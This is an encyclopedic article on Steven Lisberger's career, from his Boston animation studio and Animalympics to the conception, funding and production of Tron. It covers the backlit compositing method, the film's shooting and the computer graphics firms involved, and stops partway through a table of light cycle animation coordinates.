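# Steven Lisberger's career: from a Boston animation studio to Tron and its sequels

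## The Boston studio and Animalympics, 1973 to 1980

Steven Lisberger (born 1951) is an American animator, screenwriter and film director best known for *Tron* (1982), a Disney feature about a programmer who ends up inside a computer. It was one of the first features to make extensive use of computer-generated imagery (CGI), pictures that a computer calculates from a mathematical description of objects, light and camera position. Before *Tron*, Lisberger worked in drawn animation. For most of the 1970s he ran a small studio, first in Boston and then in Los Angeles, that earned its income from commercials and television work.

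As director or producer he has seven films to his name, the first of them a student short.

| Year | Film | Lisberger's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | *Cosmic Cartoon* | Director, with Eric Ladd |
| 1980 | *Animalympics* | Director, writer and producer |
| 1982 | *Tron* | Director and writer |
| 1987 | *Hot Pursuit* | Director and writer |
| 1989 | *Slipstream* | Director |
| 2010 | *Tron: Legacy* | Producer |
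| 2025 | *Tron: Ares* | Producer |

Computer Graphics World's *Tron* (2011) credits Lisberger, Sean Bailey and Jeffrey Silver as the producers of *Tron: Legacy*. The executive producer was Donald Kushner, whose partnership with Lisberger began in Boston.

### Art school and Cosmic Cartoon

Lisberger studied at Tufts University, just outside Boston, and at the School of the Museum of Fine Arts in the city. Biographies put his graduation in 1973 or 1974. According to the culture blog Dangerous Minds, he opened his animation company while still an art student. Richard Patterson (1982) writes in *The Making of Tron*, an *American Cinematographer* article that draws on interviews with Lisberger, that Lisberger had been making animated films for four years by the time he was 26, which also puts the start at about 1973.

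*Cosmic Cartoon*, from that year, runs for ten minutes. Dangerous Minds describes galaxies in psychedelic motion, futuristic Utopian landscapes and montages of naked dancers, all set to a synthesizer score. The details of who did what come from TMDB's *Cosmic Cartoon*, an entry in a user-written film database. The film opens on Hearst Castle, a newspaper magnate's mansion in California. The two directors rotoscoped this sequence, tracing Lisberger's live-action footage frame by frame to make drawings. Lisberger also did much of the matte painting (painted scenery that stands in for a real place), the tracing of human figures and the airbrush work, while Ladd animated the rotating Earth. The *Cosmic Cartoon* page on What Is on Disney Plus has the same text word for word, so the two pages amount to one source, though the second also names a composer, Len Scaffidi, and a production company,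 Lisberger Ladd Creations.

The film was nominated for a Student Academy Award, and in 1977 it played in cinemas across the United States as part of the anthology feature *Fantastic Animation Festival*. After tracing live-action frames for this film, Lisberger would again use such frames as raw material for artwork on *Tron*, on a much larger scale.

### The studio's paid work

Sources disagree about who founded the studio and when. In the usual biography, Lisberger and five associates formed Lisberger Studios while he was at Tufts. But in The Communication Studio's *Children's TV Show*, a former animator recalls a first professional job at the "newly-formed Lisberger-Ladd Studio in Boston", which matches the company name on *Cosmic Cartoon*. The animator had met Lisberger in college and worked at the studio, so Ladd was probably a founding partner whose name was later dropped. *Lisberger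 Studios*, on the company-logo wiki AVID, dates the founding to 1977 and gives its purpose as making *Tron*. That cannot be true of the Boston business, which had television clients and employees well before then, but it may describe the company that later went to California.

The studio's clients included the network ABC and the public broadcaster PBS. For ABC's children's programme *Make a Wish*, the animator explains, each artist took a word or phrase and animated it as a string of very short gags. For "mark", an archer aims at the mark, lets go and lands head first in the bullseye; Mark Antony asks a crowd to lend him their ears and gets a shower of them; and a bookmark slides out of its book, puts on glasses and starts to read Marx. Roger Allers, who joined in the mid-1970s on the strength of a 15-second short and a college portfolio, animated commercials and segments for *Sesame Street*,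 *The Electric Company* and the concert series *Evening at Pops*, according to Apple TV's *Roger Allers*.

Gags like these need nothing more than ordinary cel animation. An artist traces each drawing onto a cel (a sheet of clear plastic), paints it and lays it over a painted background, and a camera pointing straight down photographs the stack under lamps. The colours on film are the colours of the paint. For some of the commercials and educational films, though, Patterson reports that Lisberger used backlit animation, in which the light comes from behind the artwork. In its basic form it works like this:

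1. The animator draws the movement in the normal way, one drawing for each position.
2. An artist turns each drawing into a mask, a black sheet that is clear only where a line or shape should glow. Photographing the drawing onto high-contrast film does the job well, since such film keeps almost nothing between black and clear.
3. The camera operator lays the mask on a glass panel with a lamp underneath and puts a coloured filter in the path of the light. The camera now records coloured light coming through the gaps, with no paint involved.
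4. A longer exposure, or a sheet of diffusing material, makes the light spread a little past the edges of the line, which gives the halo.
5. For a second colour, the operator winds the film back, changes the mask and the filter and exposes the same frames again. The black areas have left the film untouched, so each pass adds its own light to the picture. Painted artwork can go onto the same frames in a pass of its own.

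The result is far brighter and more saturated than paint, but it takes a lot of labour. Two seconds of film in four colours require 48 frames and 192 separate exposures, and a mistake in any one of them can spoil the shot. This made the technique more practical for short commercials than for long films.

Lisberger never claimed to have invented backlit animation, and his studio's contribution was to create a character with it. "Everybody was doing backlit animation in the 70s," he said in a 2010 Den of Geek interview, *Justin Springer and Steven Lisberger, co-producers of Tron*, and he called the result "that disco look".

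### The glowing warrior

The character was a man made of neon lines who appeared in a film of about thirty seconds advertising the studio. AVID describes the film shot by shot. Three glowing satellites rush through space. One powers up and fires a beam at the ground far below, and the dust from the explosion forms a bearded yellow warrior with a disc in each hand. He throws the discs towards the viewer and catches them. They turn into balls of light, and he smashes them together, causing a blast that destroys him and the balls. A reddish-pink neon circle with the studio's name follows. The first half of the soundtrack has whooshes and an ominous choir, and hard rock starts when the warrior appears.

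Rock radio stations used the same animation to promote themselves, with their own logos in place of the studio's at the end. The animation could therefore serve several clients and still advertise the studio.

According to Lisberger, John Norton, an artist at the studio, drew the warrior. AVID's contributors credit the production to a different company, the Harold Friedman Consortium. Both could be true if that firm handled the job and Lisberger's artists did the drawing, but neither source states this. The date is also uncertain. Lisberger remembered that his staff "continued" the design work in California, which suggests that it had begun in Boston. He told Den of Geek that an animation studio needs its own Mickey Mouse, and that this character was to be theirs. They named him Tron, from "electronic", and the search for a world to put him in led to the feature.

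### Animalympics

The studio's first long film, *Animalympics*, began in 1976, when Lisberger was watching the Summer Olympics on television and thought of a musical parody with animals as the athletes. This account comes from a *Los Angeles Herald Examiner* article of 25 January 1980, which Cartoon Research's *Animation Anecdotes 277* quotes at length. He applied to the American Film Institute, a non-profit body that supports film-making, and received $10,000 for a short. Patterson gives the short's length as six minutes and the *Herald Examiner* as seven. TCM's *Animalympics* page also lists the National Endowment for the Arts, a federal agency, as a production company, probably because the endowment funded the institute's grants to independent film-makers.

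Lisberger then teamed up with Kushner to turn the short into a feature-length film for television. Kushner was a Boston lawyer with show-business clients who had begun to produce plays, including a stage version of Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*. He could raise money and make deals, skills that a studio living on short jobs probably lacked. NBC, which held the American rights to the 1980 Moscow Games, commissioned one special for the Winter Olympics and one for the Summer. The project cost more than $2 million, over two hundred times the original grant, and the network paid for most of it.

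The partners used NBC's money to move to the west coast, taking an outline for *Tron* with them. Patterson, who talked to Lisberger and wrote within about five years of the move, dates it to 1977. Later biographies of Lisberger, Kushner and Allers mostly give 1978. Patterson's account is the earliest, which gives 1977 some weight, but 1978 fits the production schedule somewhat better. NBC's commission is usually dated to 1978, and the *Herald Examiner* reported in January 1980 that *Animalympics* had taken a little over a year to make. The partners may have moved first and the staff later, but this is a guess.

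The new studio occupied a warehouse in Venice, a beachside district of Los Angeles. The company was known for glowing lines, but its methods there were old-fashioned. Lisberger told the *Herald Examiner* that the team felt safer "sticking to the classic methods" on its first major project and wanted the quality of old Warner Brothers and Disney cartoons. Most animated features of the time saved money by photocopying the animators' pencil drawings onto cels, but Lisberger's staff traced all 50,000 of its drawings by hand in ink.

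Bill Kroyer (1996), an animator who had left Disney to avoid working on *The Black Cauldron*, recalled in a talk that nine people did all the inking and painting. The *Herald Examiner* gives a production staff of up to 80, and Lisberger later remembered about 70. These figures need not conflict, since Kroyer was counting only one department. If those nine people finished 50,000 cels in a year, each completed about 22 per working day. Kroyer found that "pretty amazing", though he also said the film was "not the world's greatest".

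*Animalympics* is presented as a sports broadcast by a fictional network, ZOO, with continents competing instead of countries. Gilda Radner, Billy Crystal, Harry Shearer and Michael Fremer, who co-wrote the script, voice the characters, and Graham Gouldman of the band 10cc wrote the songs. Much of the film is a series of separate sketches that parody sports coverage. The main continuing story follows a marathon in which the two favourites, a goat from France and a lioness from Africa, fall in love on the course and cross the line together.

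The film depended on the Moscow Olympics, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and within weeks President Jimmy Carter was threatening to keep American athletes out of the Games. Lisberger was still joking about it in the *Herald Examiner*: "If animals are capable of having an Olympics, why not people?" NBC showed the half-hour winter special on 1 February 1980. Once the boycott was official, the network dropped both its coverage of the Games and the hour-long summer special.

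Cartoon Research also reports that no other broadcaster wanted the summer programme, that most of the planned merchandise never appeared, and that the studio went bankrupt. It is unclear when the bankruptcy happened. Kroyer's account goes straight from *Animalympics* to developing *Tron* and taking it to Disney, so at least the core of the team stayed together.

Cartoon Research also reports that the summer special was left unfinished, which is hard to reconcile with a feature of nearly 80 minutes that covers both Games. A reader who searched old newspapers for the site found British screenings of the feature by March 1980. Most likely the animation was complete, or close to it, and only the television edit was missing. The early British dates are also evidence against the idea that the feature was made to salvage the project after NBC pulled out, as is Patterson's statement that the partners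 had planned a feature-length film from the start.

American cinema distributors turned *Animalympics* down, in Cartoon Research's view because the film was so strongly American, and a limited European release did poorly. The film reached its audience through television. The same reader found an HBO showing on 2 March 1981, three years before the HBO and Showtime broadcasts mentioned in the article, and a one-hour broadcast on 4 July 1982 that was probably the delayed summer special. The Disney Channel later ran the film after cutting references to drinking, smoking, sedatives and a possible suicide. An American DVD came out in 2018.

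The film helped the people who made it more than it helped the company. Allers, its art director, who also co-wrote its story, later co-directed *The Lion King* (1994). Brad Bird, an animator on the film, directed *The Iron Giant* (1999) and *The Incredibles* (2004). Jerry Rees directed *The Brave Little Toaster* (1987). Kroyer first directed a feature with *FernGully: The Last Rainforest* (1992). In Vol. 1 Brooklyn's *Bill Kroyer’s Big Shift* (2025), an interview about his memoir, he described having to build a studio from scratch while making *FernGully*, much as Lisberger had done in Venice. Before directing their own features, Kroyer and Rees stayed on with Lisberger to draw the storyboards for *Tron*.

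## How Tron was conceived, written and sold to Disney

### Finding a world for the warrior

Lisberger had a neon warrior but no story for him when he saw *Pong*, the 1972 video game in which two players bat a square of light across a black screen. "That's the arena for him," he recalled thinking. *Pong* suited the warrior, who was also a shape of light on black and already had discs to throw.

At about the same time, Lisberger saw a sample reel from Mathematical Applications Group, Inc. (MAGI), a computer graphics company in New York State. In a 2017 TechStuff podcast interview, *Tron: He Fights For the Users*, he said that MAGI's first major contract was to simulate tanks for the military, and that the results looked like very crude video games. He followed the company's progress for years, and later put tanks in *Tron* largely because MAGI already knew how to make them.

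Lisberger's interest in computer animation led him to a group of programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who inspired the film's characters. He told Den of Geek that he was inspired by how strongly they believed in "this new realm", and that the studio had no real motives for its characters until it met them. The story became about people in their profession. David McClain (1982) writes in *The Making of Tron*, an article for the magazine *Video Games Player*, that *Alice in Wonderland* inspired the film's parallel worlds.

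Lisberger gave two accounts of how quickly he conceived Tron. In 1982 he told Patterson that the whole concept "flashed across my mind" the instant he first saw video games. In 2010 he said the parts came together over six months to a year. What came to him in that instant was probably the narrower idea of showing video games through backlit and computer animation, with the people and the plot following later. The usual date for this first idea is 1976, though Lisberger's age in Patterson's article suggests 1977. McClain says he didn't start researching the technology until 1979, which is too late for the first idea but may be when the studio began serious development.

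### The story and its argument

Kevin Flynn is a programmer who runs a video arcade. Ed Dillinger, a former colleague, stole the games Flynn wrote and used them to become a senior executive at the software company ENCOM. The company's computers are run by the Master Control Program (MCP), which began as a chess program and has grown by absorbing other software, including programs it takes from businesses and governments. When Dillinger questions this, the MCP threatens to reveal his theft, so he has to obey. Flynn breaks into ENCOM to look for proof, and the MCP uses an experimental laser to turn him into data. Inside the computer, Programs look like the Users who wrote them, and the MCP makes those who still believe in Users fight to the death in games. Flynn escapes with Tron, a security program that his friend Alan Bradley wrote to monitor the system, including the MCP. At a communications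 tower, Alan sends Tron the information he needs to destroy the MCP. Tron defeats the MCP's lieutenant, Sark, but a shield still protects the MCP. Flynn leaps into the MCP's beam to distract it, and Tron throws his disc through the gap that opens in the shield. With the MCP gone, Programs can reach their Users again, and Flynn returns to the real world with his proof.

Lisberger meant this as an argument for giving ordinary people access to computers. His message to frightened viewers was "It's scary because you are not part of it." He compared computing to photography, telling Patterson that talk of f-stops and film speeds creates a clique and leaves everybody else out. The plot is based on the same complaint, since the MCP's power depends on cutting Programs off from Users, and the heroes win by restoring contact.

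In *Video games go Hollywood*, an article for the computer magazine *InfoWorld* shortly before the film's release, Deborah Wise reports that Lisberger worried about a widening gap between people who understood computers and people who did not. He told her that video games were "a bridge to other computer technology" because they held children's attention and, unlike television, required them to take part. He was also pleased that the characters fought with discs, because children could not copy the violence at home with a real weapon of the same kind.

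By 2010, Lisberger thought the idea behind Tron had been "hopelessly idealistic". He and his colleagues had believed that the world would be much better if everyone could communicate and access the information in computers. They were urging audiences to get connected when, as he later saw it, most people had no way to do so. The worldwide network that existed then was for people who worked with the Defense Department.

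Lisberger remembers the obstacle as a little larger than it was. He said that the only computers a person could own ran on machine language, the processor's raw numerical instructions. That was true of some early kits, but not of the machines on sale while he was developing the film. Cinemore's *“Tron” The first full-scale CG movie in history*, a Japanese article, points out that the Apple II and the Commodore PET were available in 1979 and that their owners programmed them in BASIC, a language designed for beginners. But these were still hobbyists' machines, and few were connected to anything, so his main point holds.

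### Bonnie MacBird and Alan Kay

Bonnie MacBird wrote the first drafts of the script, with a good deal of input from Lisberger. She had spent four years as a development executive at Universal Studios, where she read thousands of scripts. According to *Bonnie MacBird*, a biography from LA SIGGRAPH, the Los Angeles chapter of a computer graphics society, she left Universal to write and produce with Lisberger Studios. She worked on *Tron* for two years as "the original writer" and as producer of early test shoots that combined live action with animation. Tron existed as a drawing before she arrived, and she made him a character in a story. She also developed Flynn, whom she first wrote as a more comic figure, with Robin Williams in mind for the part.

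MacBird already knew something about computers. According to dicinema.it (2025), an Italian film site that gives no source for its note on her, she learned to program with pencil and paper at school, then made punch cards at Stanford for a computer that students could use only at night. At Universal she tried and failed to get the story department to put its records in a database.

MacBird's most important contact was Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Kay had helped create object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of separate units that send each other messages, and he wanted computers simple enough for children. A reply to *Was Alan Bradley named after Alan Kay*, posted by yannis on a question-and-answer site, quotes MacBird's account. She and Lisberger interviewed several scientists, with Kay last that day. On the plane home she decided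 that the film needed a character based on him and that they should hire him as technical consultant. The character became Alan Bradley, Tron's programmer. The question also quotes a fan who reported hearing the name's origin confirmed in the directors' commentary on the 2002 DVD, so this part of MacBird's account does not seem to be in dispute.

According to the note on dicinema.it, MacBird sent drafts to PARC through an acoustic coupler, a device that carries data as sound over an ordinary telephone. Kay helped her edit them on the Alto, an early personal computer Xerox used in its own laboratories. She believes she was the first screenwriter to edit a script on a computer. They chose a typeface close to a typewriter's so the studio would not notice.

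Kay's other influence on the film is harder to establish. Cinemore credits him with the ideas for Programs with human personalities, the rebellious MCP and even the light cycles, the motorcycles that the characters race inside the computer, but it offers no evidence. The first idea would fit Kay's view of software as a community of independent units. Lisberger traced the film's theme of open access to the MIT programmers. Kay held similar views and may have sharpened an idea that was already there.

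According to another story, Kay saw a brief mention of the project in the trade paper *Variety*, contacted Lisberger and persuaded him to use CGI instead of relying on hand animation. In MacBird's account, the film-makers went to see Kay, though a message from him could have prompted the visit. The claim about CGI is more doubtful, because Patterson's article, published a month after the film opened, describes an early plan to set up the story in live action and show the computer world with a mixture of CGI and backlit animation. According to the article, Lisberger also visited MAGI and Information International Inc. (Triple-I), a graphics company near Los Angeles, while he still had no money to hire them. He remembered promising them work "one day" and being told "Mm hmmm, sure you are."

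Most of this account comes from Lisberger, who had an interest in being credited with the idea. But he told much the same story in 1982, 2010 and 2017, and his recollection of MAGI's tank contract is specific enough to suggest that the early contact was real. Kay may well have persuaded Lisberger to use more CGI or to trust it more, but is unlikely to have introduced him to it.

Another adviser, Richard Taylor, changed the plan more clearly. Lisberger met him at Triple-I, after Taylor had spent six years making effects-heavy television commercials. Their discussions led to the idea of filming real actors for the computer world too, in black and white against an empty background. The crew would enlarge each frame onto Kodaliths, large sheets of high-contrast or continuous-tone film, and treat the sheets like cels for backlit animation. The same actors could then appear in both the live-action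 opening and the computer world, which drawn characters would have separated, and still fit in visually with the computer images. Lisberger made still pictures to show the effect.

### Looking for money

Lisberger and Kushner wanted to make *Tron* independently. They borrowed against the profits they expected from *Animalympics* and put about $300,000 into development, but the Olympic boycott then wiped out those profits. The money paid for some computer animation tests and storyboards of every shot. Lisberger revised the script as Kroyer and Rees drew, so the script and the drawings influenced each other. His staff also designed the light cycles, a flying ship called the solar sailer, and the MCP, which Allers drew.

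Lisberger next tried to raise $4 million or $5 million from private backers. Patterson wrote in 1982 that these efforts "reached a standstill", even though a group of distributors was interested. Some later accounts say that Lisberger secured the money before the project stalled, but they seem to have misread Patterson, whose account is more reliable because he wrote much closer to the events. Patterson's version also agrees with what Lisberger told TechStuff, that they tried to make the film independently, "but we couldn't pull it off". Lisberger added that the failure was lucky, since the studio was naive about the scale of the work and would have had to bring in a partner or go under.

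Warner Bros., Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer and Columbia turned the film down. According to Wise, Lisberger and Kushner took it to Disney in mid-1980. Lisberger arrived with a script, storyboards and several years of work behind him, so McClain is wrong to call *Tron* an "assignment from Disney" that he won through *Animalympics*.

Disney's new management wanted more adventurous productions than the family films the studio was known for. Tom Wilhite, the vice-president for creative development, was only 29, about the same age as Lisberger. He liked the samples and persuaded the company's president, Ron Miller, to back the project. The studio still hesitated because neither Lisberger nor Kushner had made a live-action feature, the techniques had barely been tried at feature length, and Disney's staff thought the film would cost $10 million or $12 million, at least twice what the partners had been trying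 to raise.

Disney's long experience with animation helped. Lisberger's method would produce hundreds of thousands of pieces of artwork, and he thought any other company would have given up, but Disney's people were used to such numbers. "We were speaking their language," he recalled in *TRON*, an article from D23, Disney's official fan club. But computer animation frightened them, and he told Den of Geek that in those days it "was the Devil".

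### The Frisbee test

Disney agreed to pay for a test reel before committing to the film. The reel combined samples of computer footage from MAGI and Triple-I with new live-action shots of a Frisbee champion throwing a disc, as the characters would do in the games. Patterson does not name the thrower, but it was probably Sam Schatz, a former national champion. Schatz taught the actors to throw, and McClain credits him with the disc throws in the film.

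The main doubt at Disney was about faces, which, unlike glowing lines, consist of many shades of grey. Some of those shades can disappear each time film is copied, and Lisberger's method required several rounds of copying. If too much was lost, the actors' faces would look flat and expressionless, and no audience would follow them for an hour. Lisberger's still pictures could show that the look was attractive, but not that it would survive the full process in a moving shot.

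For the test, the champion wore a white costume with black lines and stood in front of a plain white background. On a photographic negative, the black lines turn clear, so light can shine through them from behind. The crew filmed in anamorphic 35mm, in which a special lens squeezes a wide picture onto an ordinary frame, and in VistaVision, which runs the film sideways through the camera to give each frame about twice the usual area. They then took the footage through all the copying and compositing that a finished shot would need.

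The results were good enough for Disney to finance the film. Most importantly, they showed that the method worked on faces, a failure that neither better computer images nor more money could have fixed. They also showed, while the problem was still cheap to fix, that the anamorphic picture did not hold up well through compositing, so the production would need a larger negative.

No one could tell from a few shots how hard it would be to repeat the process for most of a feature. Wilhite later told Lisberger that it was a good thing he had not known more, "because if I had I wouldn't have made this".

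### Rewriting and credit

With Disney involved, the script and storyboards changed again. The story became more serious, with less science and more of the religious theme in which Programs look to their Users as gods. At least one more writer, Charlie Haas, worked on the script. The title page of his fourth draft, dated 6 April 1981, describes it as "based on the screenplay by Steven Lisberger and Bonnie MacBird". The draft opens with glowing lines forming a figure while a voice talks about artificial intelligence programs that will help people in every area of life.

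The film credits Lisberger alone with the screenplay, and Lisberger and MacBird with the story. Haas has no writing credit. MacBird later spoke of a "rather bitter credits dispute". None of her original dialogue is in the film.

In Hollywood, a story credit generally covers the plot and main characters, while a screenplay credit covers the scenes and dialogue as written. The final wording of the credits is therefore reasonable, since the rewriting replaced Bonnie MacBird's dialogue and altered the tone. But the 1981 title page is good evidence that she was a full co-author of the script on which the later drafts were based, which a viewer who sees only "screenplay by Steven Lisberger" would not guess. According to *Computer Graphics World*, the sequel, *Tron: Legacy*, was credited as "based on characters created by Steven Lisberger and Bonnie MacBird".

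Electronic Games' *Disney gets sued for Tron movie* (1983) reported that Daniel Risdon, a New York film-maker, was suing Disney and Lisberger for $14 million. Risdon said he had shown Lisberger a screenplay called *Megalopolis, The Computer City*, and that *Tron* reused several of its essential elements. The article appeared while the case was pending and gave only Risdon's side. Risdon dated his screenplay to 1977. According to Patterson, Lisberger took his own outline for *Tron* to California that same year, so the dates alone do not show whose idea came first.

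## How Tron was made and received

Lisberger now had to make most of a 96-minute feature with a method that had worked for a few shots of a man with a Frisbee. CGI fills only about 15 to 20 minutes of the film. Almost everything else in the scenes set inside the computer began as black-and-white film of real actors, which the production then coloured with light, one frame at a time. "We basically sold Disney a film that we had no way to make," Kroyer recalled in Film Stories' *Why Tron didn’t get a VFX Oscar nomination in 1982*.

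### From the set to the colour negative

In one scene, Tron and his ally Yori steer the solar sailer. On the set, Bruce Boxleitner and Cindy Morgan stood in front of plain black, and Morgan pressed buttons that were not there. Patterson reports that the crew added the buttons and the whole interior of the ship on an animation stand, a table with a camera fixed above it. A shot like this went through five steps:

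1. Bruce Logan, the director of photography, filmed the actors on black-and-white 65mm film, which has a much larger frame than ordinary 35mm. They wore white costumes with black lines. Black velvet or flocked paper covered the few pieces of scenery, which had the same dimensions as the scenery that would replace them, so an actor who walked behind one disappeared in the right place.
2. After each set-up, Logan overexposed one extra frame to make the black shapes visible. The background artists used it as a guide.
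3. Once the footage had been edited, technicians enlarged every frame onto at least two Kodaliths. A continuous-tone sheet kept the greys of the face, and a high-contrast sheet suited the lines on the costume.
4. Inkers laid clear cels over the sheets and blacked out everything that a particular exposure should not show. One mask let light through only at the face, another only at the costume lines.
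5. A camera operator photographed the sheets and masks onto colour film as in ordinary backlit animation, with a separate pass for each mask and filter, until the face, the lines and the scenery were all on one negative.

A typical shot needed about 12 of these passes, and the interior of a tank needed as many as 50.

The black sets probably made the inking much harder. In the test reel, the white background had turned solid black on the negative, leaving only the costume lines clear. Logan realised that lighting every scene this way was impractical and switched to black sets. But a black background comes out clear on the negative, just as the black costume lines do, so someone had to paint the background out by hand.

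*Disney's Tron Was Banned From The Oscars For 'Cheating'* (Young, 2026) reports that the effects took more than 75,000 frames, or about 52 minutes of film. Each frame needed two Kodalith sheets and 12 passes, which works out to at least 150,000 sheets and about 900,000 exposures. The production used 13 animation stands, and Lisberger told Den of Geek that the enlargements filled two tractor-trailers. He said in CinemaTech's *Tron's 25th Anniversary* (2007) that the team finished 1,100 effects shots in nine months, or about four a day.

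Disney's own animators gave little help. Kushner said the production tried to recruit several, but none came. Much of the inking was done in Taiwan, where Patterson says more than 200 people worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week, for four months. By another count, there were 200 inkers and painters in all, only 85 of them in Taiwan, so Patterson's figure may include workers elsewhere.

Kodak numbered the boxes of Kodalith film used for Tron because each batch reacted to light slightly differently. The film-makers did not at first know that they had to use the boxes in order, so some of the glowing lines in the movie flicker. They added electronic noises to these moments to make the flickering seem like a fault in the computer world.

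### An animator on a live-action set

Disney had planned to film the actors in VistaVision. Logan had used it on an earlier film and knew that its camera was too noisy for dialogue without a huge soundproof housing, and that reloading took 15 to 20 minutes. He persuaded Lisberger and Kushner to use 65mm instead. The 65mm cameras had been out of use for years, and he had trouble finding one that did not damage the film.

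Logan could not see a finished composite until the main shooting was over. For the first three weeks he could not see his black-and-white footage either, because the laboratory had to install special equipment to process it. He therefore relied partly on Lisberger's experience as an animator to judge which images would survive the later stages, and especially to choose the shutter angle.

A film camera has a spinning disc with a section cut out, and light reaches the film only while the gap passes. At 24 frames a second, a gap of 180 degrees gives an exposure of 1/48 of a second, 90 degrees gives 1/96 and 45 degrees gives 1/192. A narrower gap reduces the blur on a moving arm, but each halving of the gap halves the light, so the crew has to double the lighting.

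If a black line one centimetre wide on an actor's sleeve moves sideways at two metres a second, it travels about two centimetres during an exposure with a 90-degree shutter. It covers any one spot for only half the exposure, so it comes out grey. A high-contrast Kodalith may not record the grey at all, in which case the glowing line vanishes whenever the actor moves. With a 45-degree shutter, the line travels only one centimetre and its centre stays almost black.

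Logan shot most of the black-and-white footage with a 90-degree shutter angle. He sometimes thought Lisberger was worrying too much in wanting 45 degrees. He later conceded that Lisberger had been right, and that 22.5 degrees might have been even better for the fastest movements.

The filmmakers were probably too cautious about focus. To keep the actors sharp enough for enlargement, Logan closed the lens down as far as he could, but in some scenes the zone of sharp focus was still only about half an inch deep. Lisberger admitted that the crew put metal lighting stands up the backs of actors' shirts to hold them still. An assistant watched each actor through a telescopic sight and signalled to Lisberger, who signalled to the actor to move forward or back. Yet Logan thought that two sequences in which parts of the picture went out of focus and the light fell away were among the most spectacular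 in the film. One is set inside a tank and the other inside the head of a Recognizer, one of the MCP's flying guard machines.

The small lens opening and short exposures required a lot of light. Logan normally worked at about 1,000 footcandles, roughly twenty times the level in a bright office, and sometimes went up to 8,000. At one point his lights were drawing 12,000 amps, and the City of Burbank warned that it would cut off the studio's power. Shooting stopped for about 45 minutes while the studio rearranged its supply.

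The light also had to be flat, because the brightest part of a face could be only about six times as bright as the darkest. Scenery cast shadows, so the crew hid lamps inside it and later removed everything but its edges. Eventually Logan built two permanently lit areas, one at each end of the stage. For an unused scene in Yori's apartment, the crew rehearsed among seven pieces of furniture, measured the distance from the lens to each object, and marked the same positions with tape in the lit area.

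Lisberger had planned on 50 shooting days but used 60, directing the last ten himself as a kind of second unit for extra shots. He often worked 14 or 16 hours a day, including weekends, to finish before an expected directors' strike, which never happened.

### The designers and effects supervisors

Three outside artists designed most of the computer world. Lisberger asked for the French comic artist Jean Giraud, known as Moebius, and Richard Taylor asked for Syd Mead, an industrial designer who had worked on *Blade Runner*. The third was Peter Lloyd, a commercial artist. Moebius was mainly responsible for the costumes, Mead for the vehicles and Lloyd for the environments and colours, but their work overlapped. Mead also designed sets, terrain and the film's logo.

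Mead started from objects the audience would recognise. For the flying carrier commanded by Sark, he drew a real aircraft carrier, placed two edge to edge and turned the flight deck 90 degrees, since a ship in mid-air does not need a right way up. His solar sailer began as a Spanish galleon. Lisberger liked it but feared that the sail's position would confuse viewers about the ship's direction, so Moebius designed the version in the film.

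Harrison Ellenshaw and Taylor supervised the effects. Ellenshaw had supervised the matte paintings for *Star Wars* and worked on the effects of *The Empire Strikes Back*. McClain credits Taylor with the main responsibility for the computer sequences, in collaboration with Larry Elin of MAGI.

### Four graphics firms

No single company could produce all the computer images, so the production hired four, which worked separately. Frank Vitz of Robert Abel and Associates, interviewed in *Original TRON* (Moltenbrey, 2011), said that Taylor saw how different the companies' techniques were and avoided complicated overlaps between them.

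| Firm | Main work on *Tron* | Type of image |
|---|---|---|
| MAGI | Light cycles, tanks and Recognizers | Objects built from simple solids |
| Information International (Triple-I) | The MCP, and probably the solar sailer and Sark's carrier | Shaded surfaces |
| Robert Abel and Associates | Teaser trailer, opening titles and Flynn's journey into the computer | Glowing lines |
| Digital Effects | The Bit, a floating shape that can say only yes or no | Many-sided geometric solids |

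Triple-I's share of the work is the least certain. Lisberger said a film recorder in Culver City, where Triple-I was based, produced the footage of the MCP. The recorder came from a Defense Department spy system. Mead designed four vehicles for computer animation, and MAGI made two of them, the light cycle and the tank. Triple-I is the most likely maker of the other two because the remaining firms had smaller, well-defined jobs.

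Abel's machines drew bright, smooth lines well but were poor at working out which lines a solid object should hide. To make a shape look solid, the team had to mask the hidden lines in repeated passes over the same piece of film. During one 30-hour shot, light began to leak into the recorder, so Vitz's colleagues sealed him into the room with duct tape, and he spent the night there in the dark, changing filters.

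The Bit was a simpler object. Wolfram's *The Legacy of TRON* identifies its neutral state as a combination of two regular solids, one with 12 faces and one with 20. Its "no" state is a spiky shape made by extending the faces of the 20-sided solid. Wolfram also explains that the film's backgrounds are dark because the systems of the time had about two megabytes of memory, so the firms faded anything unimportant to black.

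None of the firms had a practical way to combine moving actors with computer images, except as simple backgrounds, so the film mostly cuts between the two. When a light cycle forms around its rider, conventional backlit animation imitates the way a computer picture develops from an outline into a solid. MAGI's images take over once the cycle is complete.

### The light cycle

Elin told McClain to think of MAGI's system, Synthavision, as a box full of simple shapes. Each shape needed only a few numbers, such as a centre and a radius for a sphere. An animator could join shapes, cut one out of another or keep only the part where two overlapped. A box might become the body of a vehicle and a cylinder its gun. The animator also defined an imaginary camera and a light, and the computer calculated which surface the camera would show at each point in the picture and how bright that surface would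 be.

With this method, some complicated objects were easier to make than simpler-looking ones. Mead was surprised that his tank was relatively cheap to produce while the light cycle was "very, very difficult". The tank had many parts, but most were plain shapes. His first light cycle design had many compound curves (surfaces that bend in two directions at once), and the rider's helmet formed part of its outline.

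Lisberger told Den of Geek that he solved the problem over a weekend by imagining most of the vehicle squeezed between two panes of glass, which flattened its sides and removed many of the curves. He kept the windshield and the front fairing so the cycle still looked right from the side, but he had to give up the visible rider. This is Lisberger's own account, but Mead told Patterson that the design had needed many compromises, and the flat-sided cycle in the film matches the description.

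### Animation by numbers

After building an object, MAGI still needed instructions on where to put it in every frame. SlashFilm's *TRON's Innovative Computer Animation Still Required Graph Paper, Math, And A Prayer* describes how Kroyer and his colleagues planned the movements on graph paper. Engineers then typed the positions into the computer.

Each object needs six numbers per frame, three coordinates for position and three angles for rotation. In this invented example, a light cycle drives forward and then makes one of the film's instant right-angle turns.

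| Frame | Across | Up | Forward | Turn | Tilt | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 90° | 0° | 0° |

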